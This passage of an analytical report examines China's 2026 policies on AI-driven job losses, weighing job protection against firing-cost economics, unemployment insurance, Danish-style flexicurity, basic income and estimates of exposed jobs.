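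**Surveys and early warning.** Under tasks 16 to 18, agencies must share data, build early-warning models, and survey how far AI has spread and which jobs it creates or replaces. They must also add AI to their existing plans for mass unemployment. Jiangsu intends to watch industrial electricity use and wage payments for early signs of trouble. Electricity data is unlikely to reveal that an office has stopped hiring translators, but wage data might. These tasks are the least contentious and possibly the most useful, because the monthly unemployment figures cannot show whether AI or weak demand caused job losses.

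Under task 13, which is worded more firmly, officials are to press firms to respect workers' existing legal rights to pay, rest and safe conditions. No clause forbids companies to dismiss people because of AI, and none sets a penalty. Zhang Ying expects ministries and provinces to make job-risk assessment a practical obligation within one or two years, and advises companies to start keeping records now. That forecast is plausible, but no detailed rules seem to have followed in the first six weeks.

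### How this compares with the reported warning

According to the Journal, the ministry told employers not to cut jobs. In the guidelines, the General Office encourages early notice and help with finding work, which assumes that some people will lose their jobs.

The two also concern partly different workers. The reported warning went mainly to technology companies with young staff. The clause on caution covers labour-intensive industries, a term that normally suggests clothing factories or logistics rather than software firms. A young programmer would have to rely on the voluntary buffer period and on the training and job-hunting help promised to displaced workers in task 12.

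The government may have softened its position between late 2025 and October 2026, or it may prefer to use mild language in public documents and apply pressure in private conversations. The second explanation fits how Chinese officials often deal with companies. The addressees of the State Council document also matter, because a city bureau that wants to discourage a layoff can now cite its language about caution, even though it imposes no duty on the firm. The original warning may also have been milder than the Journal's sources made it sound.

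### The union newspaper wanted firmer limits

The government had heard a call for stronger rules in June. Workers' Daily, the newspaper of China's official trade union federation, ran a series on AI and workers' rights, followed by an editorial on 11 June. In *As the AI Wave Rolls In*, Zhang Weijie (2026) concedes that AI has so far affected a limited number of workers but still wants the government to revise labour law.

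Besides dismissals, the editorial is concerned about employers that require staff to train "digital avatars" of themselves and even count this work in performance reviews. The Workers' Daily series opened with a gaming-media company in Shandong that had tried to keep a former employee working as a chatbot that drew on the person's old documents. Zhang Weijie wants companies to get separate consent before they extract an employee's experience, and the government to ban unauthorised use of it after the employee leaves. The editorial also criticises opaque algorithms that assign work and set piece rates for platform workers.

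It goes further on job losses than the guidelines later did. It says decisions to adopt AI solely to reduce labour "should not be left entirely to market forces", in the translation carried by Energy Connects, and that unions and workers' representatives should have a greater say. Another article in the series, Workers' Daily's *'AI Employees' Are More Useful*, cites experts who want firms that must restructure to consult staff, reassign them and train them.

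The October guidelines include some of this. Task 13 calls for better mechanisms for consultation over workers' rights, and for action against algorithms that invade privacy or discriminate. But it gives unions no power to delay a project and creates no consent rule for digital avatars. It mostly calls for more research on protections for people who work alongside AI.

### Can policy steer AI away from replacing people?

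Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made the best theoretical case for the government's approach. Economists have long argued that firms look for technology that saves whatever is scarce and expensive. In China in the 2010s that was labour, and in 2023 the country installed 51% of the world's new industrial robots. Cai fears that firms will now keep pursuing labour-saving innovation out of habit, even where workers are no longer scarce. But Cai thinks AI is flexible enough that people can choose its direction.

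The central step is simple arithmetic:

labour productivity = output ÷ labour

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units, or 10 each, and AI raises that to 12.5 each. The firm can make the same 1,000 units with 80 workers, or keep all 100 and make 1,250. Productivity rises by a quarter either way. Cai concludes that cutting labour is only one way to raise productivity, and wants the state to use law, regulation and industrial policy to favour keeping workers and producing more. Cai also argues that the state should not be neutral between firms and workers, because workers are the weaker side.

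The second route, which saves jobs, works only if somebody buys the extra 250 units. Cai accepts this, and says that AI must raise productivity, higher productivity must raise household incomes, and higher incomes must create new demand. If firms keep most of the gain as profit, household incomes may not rise enough to create that demand. Cai also acknowledges that weak demand increasingly limits China's growth, which makes this route harder to take at present.

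Cai also concedes that firms will keep trying to cut labour costs. But if the state supplies more of what households need, Cai argues, living standards will depend less on wages, labour will become cheaper and employers will have less reason to replace it. The evidence is a comparison of 118 countries and regions, in which government spending takes a larger share of the economy as income rises. This is weak support, because the countries at the top of the scale also have some of the highest wages in the world.

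The argument is stronger for services such as elderly care, where demand grows with income but productivity is hard to raise. The state could use some of the gains from AI to pay for more of these jobs. It would need tax revenue, but officials would not have to predict what each AI system will do.

Other parts of the policy do require that prediction, and this is the most serious practical objection to it. AI Plus and the October guidelines both direct officials to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs, without explaining how to recognise such uses. Ms Guo's case shows the difficulty. An assessor who visited when AI drafted the subtitles and she corrected them would have recorded people and machines working together, which the guidelines promote. Her employer later removed her from the process, perhaps without needing a new project to do so. As Beijing News points out, nobody can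 work out how many jobs will go just from knowing that a machine has taken over a step of production. The firm may be filling vacancies, expanding or moving people elsewhere.

Wei Qijia, a researcher at the State Information Centre, proposes a narrower aim of regulating "unnecessary" displacement that brings no matching benefit to society (Yicai Global, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026). A phone bot that annoys customers and costs slightly less than the staff it replaces would be a good example. Officials could perhaps catch a few such cases, but they would need to know how much the bot saves and how well it works, and the company has better information on both.

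Cai was less hopeful about steering in 2024, when his essay *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* called large-scale job losses nearly inevitable, because countries and companies are racing each other and AI models must recoup their high cost by saving labour. The essay still asked the government to make job creation keep pace with job destruction, but it emphasised building a welfare state more. At the 2026 Bund Summit, a conference in Shanghai, Cai called AI's effect on employment highly uncertain and urged the government to prepare its institutions before the impact arrives.

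The e-commerce company JD.com began moving workers into new jobs early, which makes it a useful test of whether such jobs can appear in time. Beijing News reports that over the past two years JD has moved several thousand customer-service workers into new roles around AI. One of them, after almost ten years of answering customers, now finds and fixes the chatbot's mistakes. In June 2026 JD announced a much larger plan to send 700,000 front-line workers in batches to more than 120 vocational colleges, where they would learn to maintain and repair robots. Zhang Ying cites an estimate that robot maintenance will provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 people in the plan.

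## The case that protecting jobs holds back firms and shuts out the young

Cai's hopeful scenario requires firms to find extra customers. A firm that cannot find them can profit from higher productivity only by employing fewer people, and critics of China's policy think the government is closing off that option. They expect Chinese companies to gain less from AI than foreign rivals. They also expect employers to avoid hiring people whose work AI might soon take over, which would hurt new graduates most.

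### Firms that cannot restructure

Large American companies are cutting staff as they reorganise around AI. In the first half of 2026, the payments company Block dismissed over 4,000 people, nearly half its workforce, and Meta cut 8,000 employees and dropped plans to hire another 6,000 (The Wire China, 2026). Chan argues that Chinese technology companies cannot do the same and so will benefit less from AI. If AI agents can run a customer-service department with a tenth of the staff, a company that must keep everyone pays for both the agents and the people.

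Chan's main evidence is that JD.com's revenue per employee has fallen steadily since 2021, but that decline began years before the reported warning. Chinese firms also save much less than American firms by replacing an office worker, because average pay for office workers in China is 93,190 yuan a year (about $13,700), according to The Wire China. Chan's argument will get stronger as AI becomes cheaper and can do more of the work.

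In *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, Scanlon (2026), of the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, argues that Chinese citizens accept one-party rule in exchange for rising living standards, and that officials fear protests if living standards stop rising. Scanlon says this makes local governments surprisingly responsive. In field experiments that Scanlon cites, they answered 36% of queries from the public, compared with 22% in the United States. Officials hold AI back when it visibly threatens jobs, as with the robotaxis in Wuhan and Meituan's delivery vehicles. Scanlon concludes that China may be "structurally less capable of disruptive AI diffusion than many assume", but adds that it remains to be seen whether adoption will slow.

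The published Beijing case is not binding precedent, so Scanlon overstates its legal force by comparing it to one. The transport examples are better evidence, but officials don't treat all driverless vehicles alike. *China wants more robots but not fewer workers* (2026), an article in The Economist, reports that the firm Neolix runs about 1,200 driverless delivery vans in the city of Qingdao. Officials in the surrounding province want as many as 15,000 such vehicles by the end of 2027. Neolix carries goods between businesses. Many of the drivers it might displace are in their 60s, and few young people want their jobs. Taxi drivers and couriers are generally younger and have been better at organising strikes.

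Officials thus seem to slow AI mainly where it threatens people who can cause trouble, a narrower claim than Scanlon's. Some delays also have nothing to do with jobs. The central government stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in 2026 after dozens of Baidu's cars froze in traffic.

### How a ban on dismissals reduces hiring

The critics' arguments rely on the same mechanism from labour economics. A firm that hires someone may later have to dismiss them, so making dismissal more expensive makes hiring less attractive.

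Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 a year and produces work worth 115. The firm gains 15 in the first year. In the second year, AI cuts the value of the role to 70 with probability *p*.

If the firm can dismiss freely, it lets the worker go when AI arrives and otherwise gains another 15. Its expected gain over the two years is:

15 + 15(1 − *p*)

This is positive whatever the value of *p*, so the firm hires. Even if AI is certain to arrive, the firm gets one profitable year and the worker gets a year's pay.

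If the firm must keep the worker, it loses 30 in the second year whenever AI arrives:

15 + 15(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 30 − 45*p*

Now the firm hires only if *p* is below two thirds. Someone already in the job is safer, but an applicant for a job with a 75% risk does not get even the first year. A longer obligation lowers the limit further, so if the firm must keep the worker for a third year at the same loss, it hires only if *p* is below one half.

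China's written law falls between these two cases. Dismissing a worker after one year of service usually costs the firm two months' pay, whether or not the dismissal is lawful. That is about 17 in this example, so the firm's expected gain is about 30 − 32*p*.

| Chance that AI arrives | Free to dismiss | Pays two months' wages | Must keep the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26 | 22 | 19 |
| 50% | 23 | 14 | 8 |
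| 75% | 19 | 6 | −4 |
| 100% | 15 | −2 | −15 |

With the statutory payment, the firm still hires unless it is about 95% sure that AI will take over the role. The severance rules should therefore do little to discourage firms from hiring graduates. An instruction not to dismiss anyone would discourage them far more, because they could not end a job by paying severance. The critics' case about hiring depends heavily on the reported warning, the least well documented part of the policy.

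The real firing cost could be higher or lower than two months' pay. Jeffrey Wilson, a labour lawyer in Shanghai, told The Wire China that employers do not often meet the conditions for a lawful dismissal, and a worker who wins in court can ask for the job back. But Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, says in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. A small firm whose workers never sue may pay very little. Leah Fahy, an economist at Capital Economics, expects official pressure to fall on large or state-owned companies. If so, the effect on hiring should be strongest there.

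Firms can also avoid much of the problem by offering a one-year contract. If they let it expire, they owe a month's severance, so hiring in the example is profitable at any *p*. The applicant gets a job, though a less secure one. It is unclear whether the ministry would count an expired contract as a job cut.

### Insiders and outsiders

Thorbecke worries that rules against cutting jobs could harden a divide between "insiders with protected positions and outsiders trying to break in". The terms come from the economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower, whose *Insiders versus Outsiders* (2000) explains that replacing existing workers is expensive. Employers must pay to dismiss them and to recruit and train others, and the remaining staff may make life difficult for newcomers who accept lower pay. Insiders can therefore keep their jobs, and push for higher wages, even when unemployed people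 would do the work for less.

The part about wages fits China poorly, since workers there cannot form independent unions and employers often demand pay cuts, such as the 40% cut Zhou's employer wanted. The part about hiring fits better, but the divide is not simply between old and young. The ministry reportedly aimed its warning at companies with young workforces, so the insiders include programmers hired two years ago, while those graduating this summer are outsiders.

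Insiders who lose their jobs can also become outsiders with poor prospects. Chinese workers speak of a "curse of 35", the age at which it becomes easy to get fired and hard to get hired. The Wire China describes Deng, a 38-year-old accountant in Beijing who lost his job at a state-owned securities firm after refusing a 30% pay cut. After a year and 27 interviews, he was delivering food on a motorcycle and still looking for a job. AI did not cause his dismissal, but a worker his age who was displaced by AI would face the same employers. Critics of job protection tend to overlook how much it matters to such people.

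### What the theory leaves open

Higher firing costs should reduce both dismissals and hiring, so total employment could rise or fall. Dismissals may fall by more, because a firm faces the whole cost immediately when it dismisses someone, but only later, if at all, when it hires. Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, modelled these decisions and found that firing costs reduce firing more than hiring and slightly raise average employment in the long run.

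They were writing about large European countries after the first oil shock, when firms faced slower and more uncertain growth. AI could make firing costs a greater deterrent to hiring. If employers become nearly certain that AI will take over a role, they expect to pay the firing cost for anyone they hire into it, so the cost deters hiring almost as much as it deters dismissals.

Unions and employers cite similar findings on total employment. *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026), by the OECD's trade union advisory committee (TUAC), points to cross-country studies in which lower hiring and lower job destruction largely offset each other. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) quotes the OECD's 2020 *Employment Outlook*, which found that protection had little effect on total employment or unemployment. Critics therefore have little basis for saying that protection raises overall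 unemployment. They may still be right about graduates, because existing workers can keep more of the jobs, leaving fewer for newcomers, without changing the total.

AI can reduce hiring even where firms dismiss people freely, so a fall in graduate hiring would not prove that protecting jobs shuts out the young. Meta cut 8,000 staff and cancelled its 6,000 planned hires in the same reorganisation. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, describes the hiring freeze as a global pattern in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026).

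Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, shows how this can happen in a simulated labour market of 300 people and 25 firms, where AI systems apply for the same openings as people. When AI cost 70% as much as a human worker, about 12 fewer people had jobs than in the same market without AI. When Fofanah raised the cost of firing until no firm would dismiss anyone, the loss fell to 5 jobs. The remaining loss came through hiring, which dismissal rules do not cover.

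The loss was largest, at nearly 28 jobs, when AI cost exactly as much as a person. No firm dismissed anyone in that case, but firms expanded less than they did with cheap AI, and AI systems filled many of the openings.

Fofanah chose the numbers to illustrate a mechanism, so they are not estimates for any real country. The simulated firms also ignore future firing costs when they decide whether to open a position, so the simulation leaves out the effect the critics care about. It shows that AI alone can shut newcomers out, but not how much worse a ban on dismissals would make the problem.

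### What a layoff costs everyone else

The worked example counts only the firm's gains and losses. When AI cuts the value of the role to 70, the firm saves 30 by dismissing the worker. If the worker then spends the year unemployed, the economy loses the 70 the job would have produced. If the worker quickly finds a job producing 90, the economy gains 20. Whether the layoff is wasteful depends largely on how long people like Deng stay out of work, which the firm has little reason to consider.

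The economists Blanchard and Tirole propose making firms take the cost of unemployment into account. In their simplest model, the state pays unemployment benefits and charges firms a layoff tax to reflect that cost. Suppose the benefit is 40 a year and the tax is the same. The firm in the example would keep the worker, because dismissal would save 30 and cost 40. If AI had cut the value of the role to 50, dismissal would save 50, so the firm would pay the tax and dismiss the worker.

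*Employment Protection Reform* points out that in real labour markets some firms are short of cash and unemployed people need a reason to look for work, so the best tax may differ from the full benefit. A layoff tax also discourages hiring, and in the example a tax of 40 does so exactly as much as a ban, since the firm would keep the worker either way. Unlike a ban, however, the tax lets firms lay off a worker when keeping them becomes very wasteful. The social cost of layoffs therefore justifies a limited firing cost.

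Laid-off workers also spend less, which hurts other companies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that understand this perfectly well and automate too much anyway. In their illustrative case, a worker earns 100 and AI can do the job for 30, so the firm saves 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. Each layoff therefore costs the industry 35 in sales:

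0.5 × (1 − 0.3) × 100 = 35

With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only 3.5 of this, and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm has the same incentive, so they all automate more than is best for their combined profits. When there are very many firms, they automate twice as much.

*China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that nearly all Chinese economists expect AI to reduce incomes in the near term and weaken demand further, which could push firms to replace still more workers. The argument applies less to exporters, whose customers are mostly abroad, and Fahy says China's growth increasingly depends on exports.

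Even where the argument about demand applies, it is a poor reason to ban dismissals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing automation. Graduates who aren't hired have no salary to spend either, so a rule that reduces hiring as much as it reduces layoffs does nothing for demand.

The other reply to the critics is that slower job cuts give workers time to adjust. Thorbecke partly agrees and, despite warning about insiders, calls for a "bridge" through the "messy and uncertain middle phase" of AI's spread. Other employers can absorb a thousand displaced workers more easily over three years than in one month. Delay also helps people who cannot borrow to cover living expenses while they change careers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Beraja and Zorzi, which finds that firms automate too much when displaced workers cannot borrow in this way.

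*Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), an editorial in The Economist, counts China's approach among policies that slow change, and rejects them because holding back technology would sacrifice enormous benefits. But a firm can adopt AI and still keep its staff for a while, so protecting jobs does not necessarily hold the technology back. The practical objection is that the extra time helps only if workers have something to retrain for and someone pays for the training. Farquharson reports that many Chinese economists are unsure whether or when AI will create new jobs, and that retraining is underfunded. One warns that social security reforms could take ten to twenty years, much longer than a firm could be expected to keep people whose work AI already does.

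## The case for protecting incomes instead of jobs

Few companies will keep displaced workers on the payroll for the decade or more that social security reform might take. Some economists, and at least one Chinese technology boss, think the state should carry the risk of job loss. In the purest version, firms could dismiss people whose work AI had taken over, and a public fund would pay those people until they found another job.

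Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, applied the argument to China in an August 2026 commentary carried by The Korea Times. Frey thinks the government is holding AI back because China lacks a good safety net. Its public social spending is about 10% of GDP, less than half the OECD average. Workers have less reason to resist AI if they know that losing a job won't ruin them, and officials then have less reason to fear the workers.

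Frey's main evidence comes from England, where parishes had a legal duty from 1601 to support able-bodied people without work. The economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun found that counties that spent more per head on this relief had fewer riots during industrialisation. But Frey also mentions that Britain sent the army against the Luddites in 1812 and made machine-breaking a capital offence. Because Britain used relief and force together, it is hard to say how much the relief reduced unrest.

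### What unemployment insurance pays now

China's unemployment insurance covered 249 million people, roughly half of urban workers, at the end of June 2026, according to labour ministry figures in *中国发布丨上半年全国城镇新增就业695万人，城镇调查失业率平均值5.2%* (2026). Global Times' *China rolls out labor plan to cap urban jobless rate at 5.5%* (2026) reports that the ministry's target for 2030 is 255 million. Coverage grew by more than 4 million in the year to June, a pace that would meet the target in about a year and a half.

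Under the Social Insurance Law, a worker qualifies after a year of contributions if they lost the job involuntarily and register as looking for another. The maximum duration depends on how long they have paid in:

- one to five years of contributions: 12 months of benefit;
- five to ten years: 18 months;
- ten years or more: 24 months.

Provinces set the rate, normally below the local minimum wage. In a large city, 2,000 yuan a month is a reasonable round figure.

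In 2022 China's unemployment insurance fund paid 88.7 billion yuan to 10.58 million people, according to the Peking University School of Economics. That is an average of about 8,400 yuan each, though people drew benefits for different lengths of time. Caixin's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026) reports 161.6 billion yuan in living benefits for 2025, up 34.2% in a year, and a deficit of 9.13 billion yuan. Caixin also reports that the fund spent more in the first four months of 2026 than in the same months of any year since 2020.

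At 2,000 yuan a month, 161.6 billion yuan would support 6.7 million people for a year. Applying the 2025 unemployment rate of 5.2% to roughly 470 million urban workers gives about 25 million unemployed people in China's towns and cities. By this rough estimate, about a quarter of them draw benefits at any time. The share could be higher because smaller cities pay less than 2,000 yuan, or lower because the 161.6 billion yuan includes health-insurance contributions. Either way, the estimate fits Frey's statement that only a relatively small share of people out of work receive anything.

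The people most likely to lose their jobs often have no insurance. The 2023 Peking University analysis found that formal employees in stable jobs were well covered, while rural migrants on contracts were not and gig workers remained outside the system. China had about 301 million migrant workers in 2025, earning an average of 5,075 yuan a month (Cheng, 2026, *China's job market stable in 2025 with 5.2% surveyed urban unemployment rate*). The New York Times article *China Wants A.I. to Flourish, but Not at the Expense of Jobs* reports more than 200 million gig workers, many of whom are also migrants. A pilot scheme now insures nearly 30 million people against injury at work, many of them platform couriers and drivers. So the state can insure people without a regular employer, but it does not yet insure them against unemployment nationwide.

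New graduates get no benefit because they have paid no contributions. The fund helps them only through employers, who can receive up to 1,500 yuan for hiring a recent graduate or a registered unemployed person aged 16 to 24, as the ministry's Chen Feng explained in July. The fund spent 900 million yuan on these subsidies in the first half of 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *人社部：上半年城镇新增就业695万人，三项社会保险基金累计结余突破11万亿元*. That amount would cover 600,000 hires at the full rate.

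A means-tested minimum allowance backs up unemployment insurance, and it supported 5.95 million people in cities at the end of 2025. Many others instead fall back on gig work, which Thorbecke describes as an absorber of economic stress. Robotaxis and delivery robots threaten those jobs too.

### Insurance against losing a job to AI

In March 2025, Liu Qingfeng proposed a pilot of special insurance against AI unemployment. Liu founded the voice-recognition company iFlytek and sits in China's legislature, the National People's Congress. Sun, in *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?*, describes a scheme that the government would lead and commercial insurers would operate. A dedicated fund would protect the jobs most vulnerable to AI, and insurers would also sell their own policies. Liu also wanted free training for people on low incomes.

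Liu's outline leaves open who would pay the premiums and how large the benefit would be. The premium would depend heavily on how fast AI spreads. Suppose a policy pays 5,000 yuan a month for a year, or 60,000 yuan in total. To break even, the insurer would need 600 yuan a year from each policyholder if 1% of them lose their jobs to AI each year, and 6,000 yuan if 10% do. Nobody knows which rate is more accurate for translators in 2028, for example. Translators would also be more likely to buy the insurance than electricians, which would raise premiums further. A private insurer could go bankrupt if one new model displaced many of its customers at once, so the state would probably have to guarantee the scheme.

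Deciding who qualifies for special AI insurance would also be hard. The Hangzhou court doubted the employer's claim that AI had replaced Zhou. With special insurance, a worker and an employer would both gain by blaming AI, since the worker would collect a benefit and the employer might avoid a dispute. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem because the cause of a no-fault dismissal doesn't matter. Raising the ordinary benefit for everyone would be simpler than adding a special one for AI, though it would cost more.

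### The Danish model

Frey recommends that approach and points to Denmark, which combines weak protection against dismissal with generous benefits and intensive help to find work. Danish workers pay a fee to an unemployment fund, and the state covers much of the cost of benefits from taxes. Members who lose a job can draw up to 90% of their former pay, subject to a cap, for up to two years. In return, they must look for work and take part in training or job programmes. New graduates can also join, but they draw a lower rate.

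Frey contrasts this with Germany, where the software company SAP cut about 8,000 positions in a 2024 restructuring around AI. The company set aside 2.2 billion euros for buyouts and early retirement, which by one estimate was more than three years' pay for each affected worker in Europe.

Severance in China is much lower than that. An employer that lawfully dismisses a worker after ten years owes 11 months' pay, including notice. Under the Danish bargain, firms in China would therefore gain more from an end to unwritten pressure against layoffs than from lower severance.

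The order of the reforms matters. If China made dismissal easier before extending insurance to the uninsured half of its urban workforce, those workers would have as little job security as Danish workers but wouldn't get the benefits Danish workers receive when they lose their jobs.

### A basic income

Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China will need to go further. In March 2026 Garcia-Herrero predicted that automation would lower wages and increase youth unemployment, and said that the population could not cope without "any kind of universal basic income". The remark, quoted in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*, did not include a design for such an income or an estimate of its cost.

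A standard basic income is a regular, tax-funded payment to everyone, whether or not they work or have paid contributions. Graduates and gig workers would qualify automatically, and nobody would have to prove that AI took their job.

But it would be very expensive. China had 869 million people aged 15 to 59 at the end of 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报*. Paying each of them 1,000 yuan a month, about a third of what the average city resident spends, would cost 10.4 trillion yuan a year. That is 59% of all the tax the country collected in 2025, and more than 60 times what unemployment insurance paid in living benefits. The state would recover some of the money by taxing people who don't need it, but even a payment too small to live on would require an enormous increase in taxes.

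Cai gave a better argument for universal benefits in 2024. As jobs disappear faster, officials will find it harder to distinguish people who cannot find work from people who have stopped trying, so tests of who deserves help will work less well. Cheaper universal services, or a flat benefit for anyone who registers as unemployed, would partly solve this problem without a full basic income.

### Two workers compared

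Consider a 35-year-old whose employer dismisses him after ten years, and a graduate whom nobody hired. The National Bureau of Statistics of China puts average pay outside the private sector in towns and cities at 129,441 yuan for 2025, or about 10,800 a month. If the older worker earned that much, the two would receive the following amounts, in yuan:

| Source of money | 35-year-old | Graduate |
|---|---|---|
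| Severance plus a month's pay in place of notice | 119,000 | 0 |
| Total after winning a lawsuit for unlawful dismissal | 216,000 | 0 |
| Present unemployment insurance, 2,000 a month for up to 24 months | up to 48,000 | 0 |
| A more generous fund paying 60% of former pay for up to 24 months | up to 155,000 | 0, unless the fund also pays people who have never worked |
| Basic income of 1,000 a month for 24 months | 24,000 | 24,000 |

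The 35-year-old can draw unemployment insurance as well as severance. If he earned the average pay in private firms, 71,590 yuan, his severance and any court award would fall by almost half, but his insurance benefit under the present rules would stay the same.

The lawsuit pays the worker most if he wins, but Zhou waited from January 2025 to April 2026 for his final ruling. Severance arrives sooner, but it depends on how long someone worked, not on how long they are then unemployed. A man who starts a new job the next week gets the same 119,000 yuan as one who searches for two years and may run out of money. Insurance pays more to the man with the longer search, who needs it more. At 35, the worker could easily face a long search, because employers are wary of hiring people his age.

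He would still be foolish to give up his severance for the current unemployment insurance. Even if he stayed unemployed for the full two years, a fund would have to pay about 5,000 yuan a month to match the severance. Long-serving workers therefore have good reason to oppose a reform that replaces severance before benefits rise.

Severance and lawsuits don't help the graduate, because she has no contract to enforce, and neither does insurance tied to past contributions. If the worry about insiders and outsiders is right, a scheme meant to address it has to cover people who have never had a job, as the Danish funds do.

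### Cost and official reluctance

Better unemployment insurance would be affordable if displacement stayed modest. Since 2015 the government has cut contributions from 3% of pay to 1%. The lower rates saved employers 187.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *稳就业促增收，2026年将这样发力* (2026). Restoring the 3% rate would raise enough to close the insurance fund's deficit and double its living benefits.

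The more generous fund in the table would cost about 78 billion yuan a year for every million people drawing on it at that level of pay. The restored contributions would support 2.4 million of them, or about 1% of those now insured. If AI displaced workers faster than they found new jobs, the state would soon need money from other sources.

Higher contributions would also make employees more expensive relative to AI, which is a bad side effect for this policy. In June 2026 Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, raised the possibility of an "AI substitution tax" instead and argued that governments should put safety nets ahead of more direct investment in AI, according to Caixin's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026). Like the insurers, tax officials would then have to decide when software has replaced a person.

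Cai Fang proposed in 2025 to "distribute first" and let growth follow. The state would raise social spending now and balance its budget across generations, using the higher productivity that AI would bring. This makes sense if AI does raise productivity and the state can tax the gains. If the gains are small or go abroad, later taxpayers will have to cover the difference.

The obstacles are political as well as financial. In a 2021 speech on "common prosperity", Xi Jinping warned against a "welfarism" that supports lazy people. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has no wish to become a welfare state and little interest in slowing AI, so it is buying time. The October guidelines promise eligible displaced workers full and timely unemployment benefits, but this does little for anyone outside the system. Frey argues that reluctance to expand welfare also has a downside, because a government that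 will not insure people against AI has to slow it down.

The insurance fund already pays for some job protection by giving refunds to firms that lay off few workers. From 2026, a province can offer these refunds only if its fund had at least a year's reserves at the end of 2025. Caixin's *2025年失业保险发放1616亿元保生活待遇 同比增长超30%* (2026) quotes the ministry's position that living benefits must come first. That is the right priority for unemployed people. But if the ministry keeps the rule, a wave of layoffs would drain reserves and could end the refunds when firms were most tempted to cut staff.

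### Retraining, and work as more than pay

The Danish model depends on people eventually finding new work. China reported filling more than 5.5 million subsidised training places in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't measure how many people got jobs afterwards. Thorbecke thinks retraining policy is often "hollow" because it tends to encourage vague "human skills" such as emotional intelligence.

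Cai argues that new technology has usually created better jobs in the end, but that these mostly went to people other than those who had lost the old ones, often people of another generation. Some displaced workers moved into worse-paid work. JD.com's experience fits both sides of the argument, because its customer-service workers moved into existing jobs, while its robot-maintenance trainees will far outnumber the likely openings. Retraining seems to work best when there is a specific vacancy to fill. Otherwise, benefits paid over a long period may help more than another course.

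The ministry has tried to tie its skills subsidies of up to 2,000 yuan more closely to demand. Employees now qualify if their certificate matches their employer's industry, or if it is for digital or green work or an occupation in local shortage. A certificate that matches the employer's industry does little for someone whose occupation is disappearing, though the other kinds might help.

Even a generous benefit would not replace everything a job provides. Zhou's lawyer told the New York Times that Zhou had suffered "acute professional anxiety" as well as lost income. Supporters of job protection can fairly say that a monthly payment would not have cured that anxiety, but being kept on with nothing useful to do may not cure it either. Cai suggests that a rich enough society could redefine employment and, for example, pay an unpublished writer to write. That might give some people a purpose,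 but it would probably not satisfy a 35-year-old engineer who wants to remain an engineer.

### Should firms disclose the jobs they cut because of AI?

Any of these schemes would be easier to design if officials knew how many people AI was displacing. Thorbecke wants the Chinese and US governments to require firms to disclose AI-related job cuts. Thorbecke also argues that companies should share data on which tasks AI has changed, even where nobody has lost a job, because this would show trainers what machines still cannot do. Liu similarly proposed in 2025 that firms using AI at scale report how many jobs it displaced and how they planned to re-employ people.

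Chinese firms have good reasons not to admit that AI led to layoffs, since an admission gives workers evidence for a lawsuit and may annoy the labour ministry. American firms face neither risk, and according to Thorbecke they often use AI as an excuse for ordinary cost cutting. A count of AI job losses based on the reasons firms give would therefore probably be too low in China and too high in the United States.

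Requiring large firms to report their headcount and new hires by occupation, and where they use AI, would work better than asking managers which job cuts AI caused. Officials could check the staff numbers against social insurance records. The hiring figures would also show when firms hired fewer graduates, which a count of job cuts would miss.

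## Is AI already costing Chinese workers jobs?

China does not yet make companies that use AI report their hiring by occupation, so researchers rely on less direct evidence. They estimate which jobs AI could do, count online job advertisements, and study pay and company reports.

Some people in China have lost work to AI. Chan and Fu (2026), in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*, cite Chinese media reports that the number of live-action micro-dramas, short serials made for phones, fell about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Studios had turned to AI-generated actors and sets. One 22-year-old producer lost her job in February after her employer made the switch, according to a Reuters report in The Manila Times, *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026).

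It is much less clear whether AI has affected the labour market as a whole. Since late 2023, employers have shifted their job advertising away from office work that AI can do, and AI is probably part of the reason. Nobody has shown that AI has reduced total employment in China.

### Citi's estimate of 70 million jobs

The figure news reports quote most often comes from the bank Citi. In the April podcast *China’s AI-Driven New Economy* (2026), Citi's chief China economist, Xiangrong Yu, said that about 30% of employment had high exposure to AI. "Out of that", Yu added, about 9.6%, or around 70 million jobs, could be at risk of displacement.

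That wording could mean 9.6% of all jobs or 9.6% of the exposed ones. The number of jobs shows which Yu meant:

70 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ 730 million

This is roughly China's whole workforce, so the 9.6% refers to all jobs. If it referred only to the exposed 30%, the number at risk would be about 21 million. Citi puts the share at risk at 13.6% for workers in their twenties, according to the Reuters report.

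Citi did not explain in the podcast how it separated jobs at risk from jobs that are merely exposed. Most exposure estimates start from tasks, however, and one for China shows the usual steps. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), in a Peking University review of research on AI and inequality, describe how the economist Zhang Dandan and colleagues built it:

- They took about 1.25 million advertisements that the recruitment site Zhaopin carried between January 2018 and May 2024, and extracted the duties in each.
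- They matched these duties to 2,087 work activities in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.
- They had an AI system score how likely a language model was to be able to replace each activity.
- They combined the scores for each job, giving more weight to its more important activities, and then averaged them by occupation.

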